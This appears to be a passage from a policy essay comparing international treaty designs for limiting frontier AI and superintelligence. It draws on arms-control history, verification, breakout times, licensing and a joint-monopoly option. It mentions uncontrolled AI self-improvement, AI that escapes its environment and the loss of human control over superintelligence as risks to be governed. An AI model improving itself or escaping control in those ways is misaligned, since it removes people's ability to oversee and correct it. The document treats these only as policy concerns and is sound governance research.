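### Condemning a practice

Stigma might attach more easily to a development practice than to superintelligence itself. The best candidate is AI self-improvement without human control, in which AI systems design and train their successors while no person understands or approves the changes. An engineer can recognise and report this before a superintelligence exists. It is also less familiar than AI in general. A hospital may want a model that reads scans, but it has no reason to want one that rewrites itself. Britain's proposed ban would criminalise much automated AI research.

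Biologists have maintained a line of this kind against starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, though researchers in several countries may lawfully edit human embryos in a laboratory. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos. The line was clear enough for other scientists to see at once that he had crossed it, and they condemned him within days. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

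AI research has no equally obvious step. AI laboratories already use coding agents for much of their work, and they can move gradually from agents that write code to agents that run the whole project. Companies would make this shift privately, and competitors who suspected one another of it would be tempted to follow. Requiring a person to approve each change might not help much if that person approved hundreds a day without understanding them.

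The nuclear taboo faced a similar problem, because engineers kept designing smaller nuclear weapons that were harder to distinguish from large conventional bombs. The taboo survived because it covered every nuclear weapon, whatever its size. A comparable rule for AI would forbid any system to train or modify another unless a person understood and controlled the work. Breaking that rule would be easier to stigmatise than exceeding a limit on autonomy. But the rule would also outlaw some of the automation that speeds up AI research, and the leading companies would probably be the first to ask for exceptions.

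## What happens under each design when a state cheats or leaves?

If stigma does not stop a government from violating a treaty, the treaty depends on the other parties noticing the violation while they can still do something about it. The bans on biological and chemical weapons both apply equally to all parties, but only the chemical ban has inspectors, and the two have failed in very different ways.

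### With and without inspectors

States signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. In 1973 the Soviet Union, which had already signed, set up Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical and vaccine company that served as cover for weapons work. At its peak the Soviet programme was the world's largest, with 25,000 to 32,000 staff, according to FAS's *Biological Weapons*. About half of them worked on cures and antidotes, which fit the company's civilian cover.

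Other governments learned most about the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected in October 1989, and Ken Alibek, its deputy director, followed in 1992, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland. Biopreparat had existed for 16 years when Pasechnik left. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin told George H. W. Bush that the American allegations were true, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. Historians still do not know why the Soviet Union wanted these weapons or whom it meant to use them against. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that even a 900-page study could not settle the question. A government deciding whether to trust a rival to keep an AI treaty should therefore be wary of the argument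 that cheating would make no sense.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) did much better with the weapons that governments admitted to having. Eight states declared stocks, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes, the OPCW (2023) announced. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. The original deadline was 29 April 2007, as IDSA (2023), an Indian defence institute, notes, and the convention allows a five-year extension. The United States destroyed its last munition on 7 July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline.

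Undeclared weapons are harder to deal with. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Bashar al-Assad's government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria dealt with them only after its government changed. The other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had punished Assad's Syria by suspending its voting rights, which they restored in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The convention could survive 42 hidden bombs because they were a tiny part of what it had eliminated, but one hidden superintelligence could defeat the purpose of an AI ban.

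The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) exempts the five nuclear-weapon states from compulsory safeguards, so its inspectors don't have to handle the hardest cases. If one of those states built another thousand warheads, inspectors would have no violation to report. Only the non-nuclear states in the lower tier can cheat by acquiring the bomb. Iraq, an NPT member, tried to do so and hid how far its nuclear programme had advanced until the Gulf War of 1991.

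### What would inspectors have to establish?

Under an equal ban on AI, inspectors would have to confirm that nobody is doing forbidden training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides much of this work into finding the world's AI chips and showing that the known ones are not being used for a large training run.

Inspectors could start locating chips now by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Checking what the chips do is harder. A data centre could keep a record of every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. The data centre passes if its record holds up and the unexplained hours of chip time are too few for a forbidden run. Engineers could also limit a cluster's outside connections to speeds that are enough for answering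 users' questions but too slow for training spread over many sites. Most of these methods need years of development, though Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology.

A tiered treaty would require the same proof from the lower tier. In the upper tier, inspectors could ignore the size of a training run, but they would still have to know whom it was for, because a permitted state could train a model on behalf of a forbidden one. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring is easier when fewer governments have large numbers of chips. This helps a tiered treaty, which would keep most countries' holdings small, but as long as chips remain concentrated where they are now, it helps an equal ban just as much.

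The hardest version to inspect would let the United States and China keep developing frontier AI but ban superintelligence for everyone. Any very large training run would violate a low ceiling, but under this version large runs would be normal. Inspectors would have to judge whether a particular run was about to produce a system far more capable than the last, which developers themselves often cannot tell.

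### The price of letting inspectors in

A state that is complying with a treaty may still refuse inspection. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace the failure of many arms control talks to a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors have to see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by having a deal, G is how much better off the cheater would be armed than punished, and k is the cost of trying. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the deal deters cheating if

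(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of S = 10, G = 60, k = 1 and λ = 10%, monitoring has to expose at least 44% of unfinished efforts. If cheating is more valuable, with G = 100, the minimum is 89%. If G stays at 60 but the cheater works faster, with λ = 15%, the minimum is 76%. Superintelligence would raise both G and λ, since it might be decisive and a state with enough chips might build it quickly.

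A deal needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but the monitoring must also be safe for the inspected state. If inspectors learn so much that their own government would do better by attacking or building up its forces, that government may break the deal itself. No agreement is possible when deterring cheating takes more monitoring than would be safe. If inspections exposed nothing except cheating, some level of monitoring would always be enough for a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

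Iraq is their starkest case. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that hid those programmes. That office also ran his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to have him overthrown and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, which led to the 2003 war. Under an AI ban, a Chinese refusal to open a military data centre could be just as ambiguous.

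The INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better inspection methods can help. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same from Soviet inspectors. They settled on narrower access, including a sensor at the exit of one Soviet factory that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

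*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this trade-off to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Civilian and military AI look alike, so inspectors would need to see a great deal, and AI is part of so many other activities that they would learn many unrelated secrets. The paper argues that control has better prospects for superintelligence, where it could work even if the balance between transparency and security were imperfect. A limit on training also requires less disclosure, because inspectors need to know how much computation a data centre does and for what kind of job, but not how every army or hospital uses its models.

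Coe and Vaynman suggest using a neutral monitor that reports only whether a state is complying. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not give most of its parties this protection. Its technical body would pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors all its code and data, and both governments could see anything the technical body recorded. In a tiered treaty modelled on the NPT, the lower tier would be exposed in the same way while the upper tier revealed nothing.

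Tiers have one advantage in the model. Coe and Vaynman note that limiting a technically skilled state to a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few extra warheads add little to a hundred. By the same logic, one secret superintelligence would matter most if no others existed. But this reasoning is about the balance of power. If the danger is that people lose control of a superintelligence, a secret one is as dangerous in a world that already has two as in a world with none.

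### Five years or seven hours

Monitoring is only useful if it leaves time to respond, and that depends on breakout time. Suppose that a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, about the speed of an H100, and that training uses 40% of this capacity. The time that n chips need to reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations is

10^24 / (n × 10^15 × 0.4) seconds

With 16 chips, the most anyone could keep unmonitored under the draft, this is about 156 million seconds, or five years. With 100,000 chips, it is 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours. Scher and colleagues get two years for 16 chips because they assume faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% utilization.

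A state that passed the ceiling would break the treaty but would not yet have a superintelligence, since developers have already trained many models beyond that level. A run a hundred times larger would take 29 days on the same 100,000 chips. It is unclear how much of a safety margin those 29 days provide, because nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need.

The draft's procedures are quick by diplomatic standards. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, and it must admit challenge inspectors within 24 hours of the Executive Council approving the visit. A large data centre could still pass the ceiling before the acknowledgement was due. An equal ban would therefore have to rely on inspectors and instruments stationed permanently in the large data centres. Scher and colleagues provide for this, and add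 that other states could more easily disable chips gathered in a few known places.

Breakout time therefore depends on who physically holds the large clusters. The draft lets existing data centres stay where they are, under their present owners, and most of the biggest are in the United States. If the treaty collapsed, an American company could pass the old ceiling the same day, while Kenya would first have to buy chips and build a data centre. An equal ban that leaves monitored clusters in a few countries keeps part of the inequality of a tiered treaty, even though every country follows the same rule.

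Scher and colleagues mention ways to reduce it, though the draft includes none of them. The United States and China could each install switches that permanently shut down the other's clusters, or require new chips to stop working unless several parties keep renewing permission. Governments could also move important clusters to third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. Unless other states held some of the switches or permissions, the first two measures would protect the United States and China from each other but do little for Kenya.

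If the United States or China cheated, it could veto any finding against itself, and the other would have to resort to sanctions, sabotage or force. Under either design, the two leaders could act together against a small country that cheated. The designs differ if one of the leaders trains superintelligence, which would at least violate an equal ban but would be legal under a tiered treaty that let the leaders build it.

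### Leaving openly

A state can also withdraw by giving notice. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the exit clauses of earlier treaties. None of those treaties includes a condition for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. Most cover only early withdrawal by a state, and several require that state to cite "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. Finke lists six months' notice for the NPT, but Article X of that treaty requires three.

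| Treaty | Notice required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | North Korea, though many states do not recognise its withdrawal |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States, in 2002 |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months | Nobody |
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year, after the first four years | Nobody |
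| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after the first three years | The United States, twice |
| Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 | 2 years, after a minimum term of about 14 years | Japan, whose notice ended the treaty for everyone |

If no state leaves a treaty, that proves little about whether its members are complying. The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention but never used its exit clause, because a secret violator gains more by staying in while others comply.

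Finke recommends that an AI agreement require four months' notice of withdrawal. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have accepted a limit on training and would need warning if an outsider began to catch up. He chooses four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long. If no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause. Under the general law of treaties, a party could then normally leave only if all the others agreed or if circumstances had changed fundamentally.

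Four months' notice would protect the signatories from an outsider, but it would protect weaker signatories much less from a leader. If the United States gave notice, it would keep its data centres intact during those months and could start training when they ended. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice and, more importantly, require the departing state to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. They acknowledge that this goes beyond anything they found in earlier treaties. A small state might comply to avoid an attack. The United States or China seems unlikely to hand over its data centres to leave a treaty it had already judged to be against its interests.

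Under a tiered treaty, the leaders would have little reason to leave, since it would restrict them only lightly. Lower-tier states would be more tempted, as Japan was under the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty, whose relative success Finke cites as a reason to do without a withdrawal clause, allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five it allowed Britain or the United States, and Japan left after failing to win equality. Japan had shipyards and could start building at once, whereas a lower-tier state without large clusters would need much longer. A tiered AI treaty could therefore probably survive the departure of most of its members, though not of one with its own chip industry.

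Finke would also limit the whole agreement to five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A fixed term might persuade governments to sign an equal ban that they would reject if it lasted decades. But as Finke acknowledges, developers who expected the agreement to lapse could use the time to prepare, and the countries with the large clusters would be best equipped to do so.

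## Could the tiers be drawn between licensed companies instead of states?

Companies rather than governments own most of the large clusters, so negotiators could also draw the line between licensed and unlicensed companies. Any company in any country could build advanced AI if it met one international standard and held a licence, and nobody could build it without a licence. The rules would still have an upper and a lower tier, but no state would belong to either.

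Companies may also be easier to regulate than models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument that rules for individual models may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier AI. American law has regulated companies for centuries, especially in fields such as finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

### How certification would work

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a scheme of this kind. A new International AI Organization would write minimum safety standards with help from companies and national regulators. Each state would put the standards into its own law and issue the licences. The organisation would then check whether the state's law met the standards and whether its officials could enforce it. If so, it would certify the state rather than individual companies.

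A certified state might have to require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP, and would have to describe the data, training procedure and hardware in advance. A company that trained large models would itself need a licence, which would depend on its security and past compliance. Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would also need one, and their operators could not sell computing power to unlicensed companies.

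Members would enforce the standards through trade. They would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell that country chips. Trager and colleagues think world trade rules would allow this, because they permit safety measures that are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

They also consider making these trade bans a condition of certification. Punishing a violator normally takes political effort, which every government would prefer to leave to others. Under this condition, continuing to trade with a violator would take the effort instead, because it would put a government's own certificate at risk. The arrangement would be strong while the big markets stayed in, but if one left, the others might drop their bans too.

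Each state would inspect its own companies, so OpenAI would show its code to American officials but not to Chinese ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lacks this protection because its technical body would pass what it learned to both governments. But other countries would then have to trust an American regulator's account of American companies. The organisation might also need to know about secret advances in algorithms to set its standards well. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state could recommend a standard without giving its reasons, but they concede that this might persuade fewer governments.

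### The aviation precedent

Governments already regulate airlines in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, audits each state's oversight of its airlines and publishes the results. National governments decide which foreign airlines and crews to keep out. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can ban the airlines of any that don't from the United States. China accepts a foreign crew's licences only if the rules they were issued under are at least as strict as ICAO's.

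Poorer countries can get help to comply. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of that. Still, rival powers have kept to common standards for a dangerous technology for eight decades, and the 52 governments that negotiated the founding convention took only about a month. Trager and colleagues expect AI to be harder, because the great powers, which had similar goals for aviation, want different things from AI regulation.

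The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that people who propose copying institutions from other fields seldom examine how well those institutions fit AI. Aviation regulation fits only in part, because a government can refuse to let a foreign plane land, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet or download a copy. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that export controls would have to improve to deal with software.

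Aviation regulators also know what to test. Engineers can bend a wing until it breaks, but they have no agreed test of whether people could keep control of a much more capable AI. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that OpenAI's June 2026 plan for American law depends on ways of measuring loss of control and AI self-improvement that nobody has developed yet.

*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* answers that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power had no mature safety science at the start either. Regulators set a standard, and the pressure to meet it produced the science. That is a good reason to begin testing AI now, but aviation engineers also learned a great deal from crashes, and the developers of an uncontrolled superintelligence might not get a second attempt.

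### Equal on paper

On paper, licensing avoids discriminating between states. It has no cut-off date and no list of privileged countries, and a company in Nairobi would face the same test as one in California. Licensing therefore meets Franck's demand, that a rule treat like cases alike, far better than the NPT does.

Companies in the United States and China would probably hold most of the licences for frontier AI. Trager and colleagues reproduce a count of significant machine learning systems released in 2022: 16 from the United States, eight from the United Kingdom, three from China and no more than two from any other country. Private investment in AI that year was about $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China and $4 billion in Britain. These figures are old, and much of Britain's count probably came from Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner. The leading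 group is still small, with roughly five frontier laboratories by Khan's count. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* would start with the ten to twelve developers that spend at least $10 billion a year on AI research, and the first four it names are Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

Licensing could also protect those companies from competition. Khan calls audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" that a start-up would reach just as it tried to join the frontier. Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would concentrate power and probably do more harm than good. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to have legal power to block dangerous AI. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own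 dominance.

The cost of a licence is probably a minor obstacle at the frontier, though. If a competitive model costs $500 billion over four years, as Leicht estimates, an audit adds little to the total. Even free licences would not put a Kenyan company in the upper tier. The licence cost matters more if the threshold is low, because smaller companies would then have to pay it too.

A bigger worry is that the companies could influence the standards. Most of the people who know how to test frontier AI work for the companies that build it, and Khan warns that a regulator that keeps revising its standards is always open to such influence. Trager and colleagues point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, as a way to limit this. Its environmental, social and economic members form three chambers with equal voting power, so the timber companies cannot outvote everyone else.

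### Companies and their governments

A government could also use licensing to favour its own companies. It might approve a national champion quickly and keep finding faults in a foreign competitor's application. Certification would test whether a country's licensing worked in general, so it could easily miss a few biased decisions.

Governments could also avoid licensing by building AI themselves. Trager and colleagues cover only civilian AI, which excludes anything built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. They argue for this limit on the grounds that private companies lead the field and military agreements would take longer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the EU's AI Act also exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and that similar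 exemptions recur elsewhere. If a regulator refused a company a licence, its government could take over the project and continue it as military research.

The trade penalties would be unequal too. If the organisation refused to certify Kenya, Kenyan companies would lose foreign customers and access to chips, whereas other countries would have to give up American models and chips to punish the United States in the same way. Europe could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but few other places have anything comparable.

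The United States might well fail an honest audit today. MacCarthy describes its controls on models as a de facto licensing regime, but Congress has not passed a general licensing law. California, New York and Illinois have laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In July the White House was close to finishing a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release, though Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) noted doubts about how voluntary it was. OpenAI's plan would make testing compulsory, but evaluators could not block a release, and a company could release its model if they missed their deadline. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block dangerous models.

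### Could more countries qualify?

Supporters of licensing can point out that its upper tier would stay open. India could never become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, however responsibly it behaved, but an Indian company could apply for an AI licence at any time. This openness would be worth more if certification guaranteed that the company could buy the chips it needed. Trager and colleagues treat certification as necessary for chip exports but probably not sufficient, so the United States could still refuse a certified country for other reasons.

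Shared testing would help countries that could not afford to build their own regulator, keep up with new standards and protect sensitive data from hackers. The organisation would inspect a country's companies at its government's request, while the government kept the power to punish them. Foreigners might also trust a certificate from international inspectors more than one from a small country's unfamiliar ministry.

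Countries could also license branches of foreign companies. If an American company trained a model in Kenya, a Kenyan regulator could inspect the work and require the company to hire and train local engineers. Kenya would gain skills and some control over what happened on its territory. But the parent company would still own the model, and the US government could order the company to withdraw.

The membership of the organisation's board could also change. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves board seats for the ten countries that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology at the time. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, alongside seats for countries without frontier developers. The leading countries would still have extra influence, but they could lose it if others overtook them.

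These measures would make licensing fairer than a fixed club of states, but its effects would stay unequal for many years. Its effect on the leading developers may matter more to countries without frontier AI. Suppose a licence required a safety level of at least 0.9 in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, where fully hostile teams know nothing about anyone's capability. Every team would choose 0.9, because none would want to fall behind by taking more care. The risk of disaster would be 10%, down from 50% with two teams or 80% with five. A club that only kept newcomers out would not have this effect. The licence would have it only if regulators could measure safety, and a 10% risk is still very high.

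### Licences below a ceiling

A treaty could reduce that risk further by licensing AI up to a certain level and forbidding everyone to go beyond it. ControlAI's plan *A Narrow Path*, which aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, takes this approach. Under ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and data centres would need one above 10^17 operations per second, roughly 100 H100 chips. Companies that built applications on a licensed model would also need a licence, but approval would be automatic unless they made the model much more capable. No licence would permit AI that surpassed people at general tasks, escaped its designated environment or improved other AI systems.

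*Red Teaming A Narrow Path* (Giftson T, 2025) found that the plan's licensing lacked equity and that states needed more incentives to sign.

The Future of Life Institute made related demands during the UN General Assembly in September 2026. In Aguirre (2026), *Statement*, its chief executive called on every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm, halt the most dangerous capabilities and shut out companies that could not meet basic safety requirements. Under his proposal, executives could face criminal charges if their systems caused significant harm. Unlike Trager and colleagues, he did not propose an international body to check the regulators, and he would exclude companies, rather than countries, from markets.

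His licence would also be much harder to get. Companies would have to "guarantee that systems are controllable and safe" both before developing them and before releasing them. Nobody can guarantee that for superintelligence, so an honest regulator would have to refuse every application to build it. This would in effect ban superintelligence until somebody could give that guarantee, but each country's regulator would decide for itself when that had happened.

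| Proposal | What needs a licence or approval | What nobody may build | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Training above about 10^24 FLOP, large AI companies and data centres | Nothing specified | National regulators, audited by an international body |
| ControlAI | Training above 10^25 FLOP, data centres and some applications | Superintelligence, and AI that escapes or improves other AI | Independent national regulators |
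| Aguirre's demands | AI systems, before development and before release | AI with the most dangerous capabilities, especially self-improvement | Each country |
| Global compute cap | AI between two thresholds | Human-level AI and anything beyond it | States, which report suspects to the UN Security Council |

The last row shows that the combination can be written as a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets a Danger Threshold, above which developers must show that they follow safety rules, and a higher Moratorium Threshold, which nobody may cross. *Taking control* (2023) uses the same two levels but lets one multinational consortium work above the upper one. The first treaty's central rule is an equal ban, and licensing applies only below the Moratorium Threshold.

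Negotiators would have to decide how much room to leave for licensed work. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals and lists both Miotti and Aguirre as starting to regulate at 10^25 FLOP and prohibiting training above 10^27. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets its ceiling a thousand times lower, at 10^24 FLOP, which is where Trager and colleagues would start requiring a licence. India could lawfully train much larger models under the 10^27 ceiling, but everyone would have a smaller safety margin.

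The higher ceiling would be easier to enforce against unlicensed developers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s but might miss smaller ones. Under the assumptions of the earlier breakout calculation, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in three days but need about eight years to reach 10^27.

Licensed companies would be harder to restrain than states. SpaceX's Colossus 2, with the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s, could reach the ceiling of 10^27 FLOP in about 25 days. If SpaceX already had a lawful model trained to nine-tenths of the ceiling, it could exceed the limit in two and a half more days, so a treaty that licensed companies would need permanent inspectors too.

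The ceiling would also have to fall as algorithms improved, by about two thirds a year at the current pace. Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human proposes letting an agency lower the ceiling for this reason, or raise it if that became safe. Licensed companies would have a strong reason to oppose each reduction, because they would have spent billions on data centres built for larger runs.

For the ban to be equal, the ceiling would have to apply to armed forces as well as companies, as it does in the 2023 treaty. Otherwise the United States or China could lawfully build, in a military laboratory, systems that it forbids its companies to build. But inspectors would then need access to military data centres, which Trager and colleagues left out of their scheme.

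## Could one international body build the most advanced AI for everyone?

If the treaty exempted armed forces, a company that failed to get a licence could continue its work in a military laboratory. An international monopoly would close that loophole by moving the most advanced work from companies and armies to one joint body. No state would be allowed to build frontier AI on its own, so the central rule would be the same for everyone, as under an equal ban. But the work would continue, and the states that ran the joint body would have to share control of it.

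Governments have seriously discussed a similar plan once before. In 1946, the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international agency take over the dangerous parts of nuclear technology everywhere.

### The atomic plan of 1946

Scientists had suggested international control of atomic weapons before anyone had tested one. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned President Franklin Roosevelt of a future arms race and urged him to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating. Early in 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of consultants, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, to work out a policy.

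*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that inspectors could not enforce a treaty while nations competed in atomic energy. It proposed ending that rivalry by creating an Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made material for bombs, and do all research on explosives. Countries could keep safer reactors and do other research under licence. Inspectors would then have a much simpler job, because anyone else who operated a dangerous plant would be breaking the rules, whatever the plant was for.

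The consultants also worried that a country might seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. The Authority could not defend them against a national army, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposes spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country seized its share, the others would have similar plants of their own. The consultants thought the others would also have time to respond, since the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war.

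The plan had a technical flaw. The consultants wanted to supply national power stations with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a bomb, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is impossible. An AI monopoly could make a similar mistake about the computing power it let countries keep, because an amount that is harmless today may be enough to train a dangerous model once algorithms improve.

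President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he changed the plan. Under his version, private companies would keep much of the mining and refining, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only after an adequate system of control was operating.

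Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with something close to an equal ban. Every party would renounce atomic weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, though only the United States had any. According to the press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, each party would also have six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations. The Security Council would oversee the agreement and keep its veto.

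The Dutch delegate, van Kleffens, objected that prohibitions without inspection had failed before. In *Soviet's Proposal*, another press report, he recalled that thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteriological warfare, but the major states kept researching these weapons and had large stocks of them during the war.

### Whose concession comes first?

Both governments said they were willing to give up the bomb eventually, but they disagreed about what each would have to do first and what would happen if the process stopped halfway.

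American planners always put their own country's main concession last. In November 1945, the science adviser Vannevar Bush proposed that scientists first share basic research, that inspectors then visit each country's facilities, and that the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after that. A month later, the State Department loosened this sequence by allowing one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants left most of the timetable to negotiators but wanted the Authority to begin with raw materials. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that the United States would still be "in a favorable position" if the plan collapsed halfway, which gave Soviet readers a good reason to refuse it.

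Baruch's version made this worse because it began with a survey of Soviet resources and required nothing comparable from the United States at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn the Soviet secrets and then abandon the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, made the same objection at the time. He said the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. The Soviet newspaper Pravda asked why the United States could go on making bombs for most of the transition.

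Gromyko's sequence had the opposite fault, because the United States would have lost its bombs in three months, before anyone had shown that inspection worked. He also complained that Washington was making the ban conditional on its own plan. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reports him as saying that no country had the right to say "either accept our plan or we will refuse to conclude the convention".

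The argument about the veto took up a lot of time but mattered less. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all noticed that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it, and even go to war, without a vote. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice killed it.

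A better timetable would probably not have saved the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to make them fail. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and disliked foreign inspectors. Soviet records in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister doubted an agreement was possible or even desirable. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

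An AI monopoly would raise the same problem of order, because the United States has far more computing power than China. Suppose the United States has 1,000 units and China has 100, and both must hand everything over to a joint body. If each gives up 100 units, China has none left and the United States has 900. If each gives up the same share at every step, the United States keeps its ten-to-one lead until the last one. For the two to be level before then, the United States would have to give up 900 more units than China. It would have to move much faster than China, roughly as Gromyko wanted.

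The location of the surrendered chips would matter as much as the timetable. If the joint body installed many of them in China, the American advantage would shrink at each step. Chips are also easier to exchange in small batches than secrets. Neither side could take back a secret after revealing it, whether China had told inspectors the location of a hidden data centre or the United States had shared the weights of its best models. Negotiators could at least schedule those two disclosures for the same day.

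### From uranium to chips

Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the idea as an alternative to NPT+, their club of major powers, and to verified limits on every state. The body would control an essential input, most likely advanced chips. Countries could still write code and analyse data, as long as none could create the most powerful AI without the body. The researchers think AI may suit a monopoly better than nuclear technology did, because the cost of computing power already favours a few large developers.

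They also suggest ways to stop one member from taking over. Computers could require electronic keys from several major powers before starting a training run. More crudely, the body could put its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the best-known detailed version of this idea. It proposes a single research centre in a neutral country such as Singapore. Nobody outside the centre could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, the same limit that Scher and colleagues later chose. Members would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs, and would lower the limit as algorithms improved.

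The United States and China could lead the consortium with a group of supporters, but any country could join. Its researchers would first try to match existing models with designs they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly build more capable ones; otherwise they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would share the results, beginning with scientific and medical discoveries, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. Hausenloy and colleagues don't propose a voting rule, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the plan.

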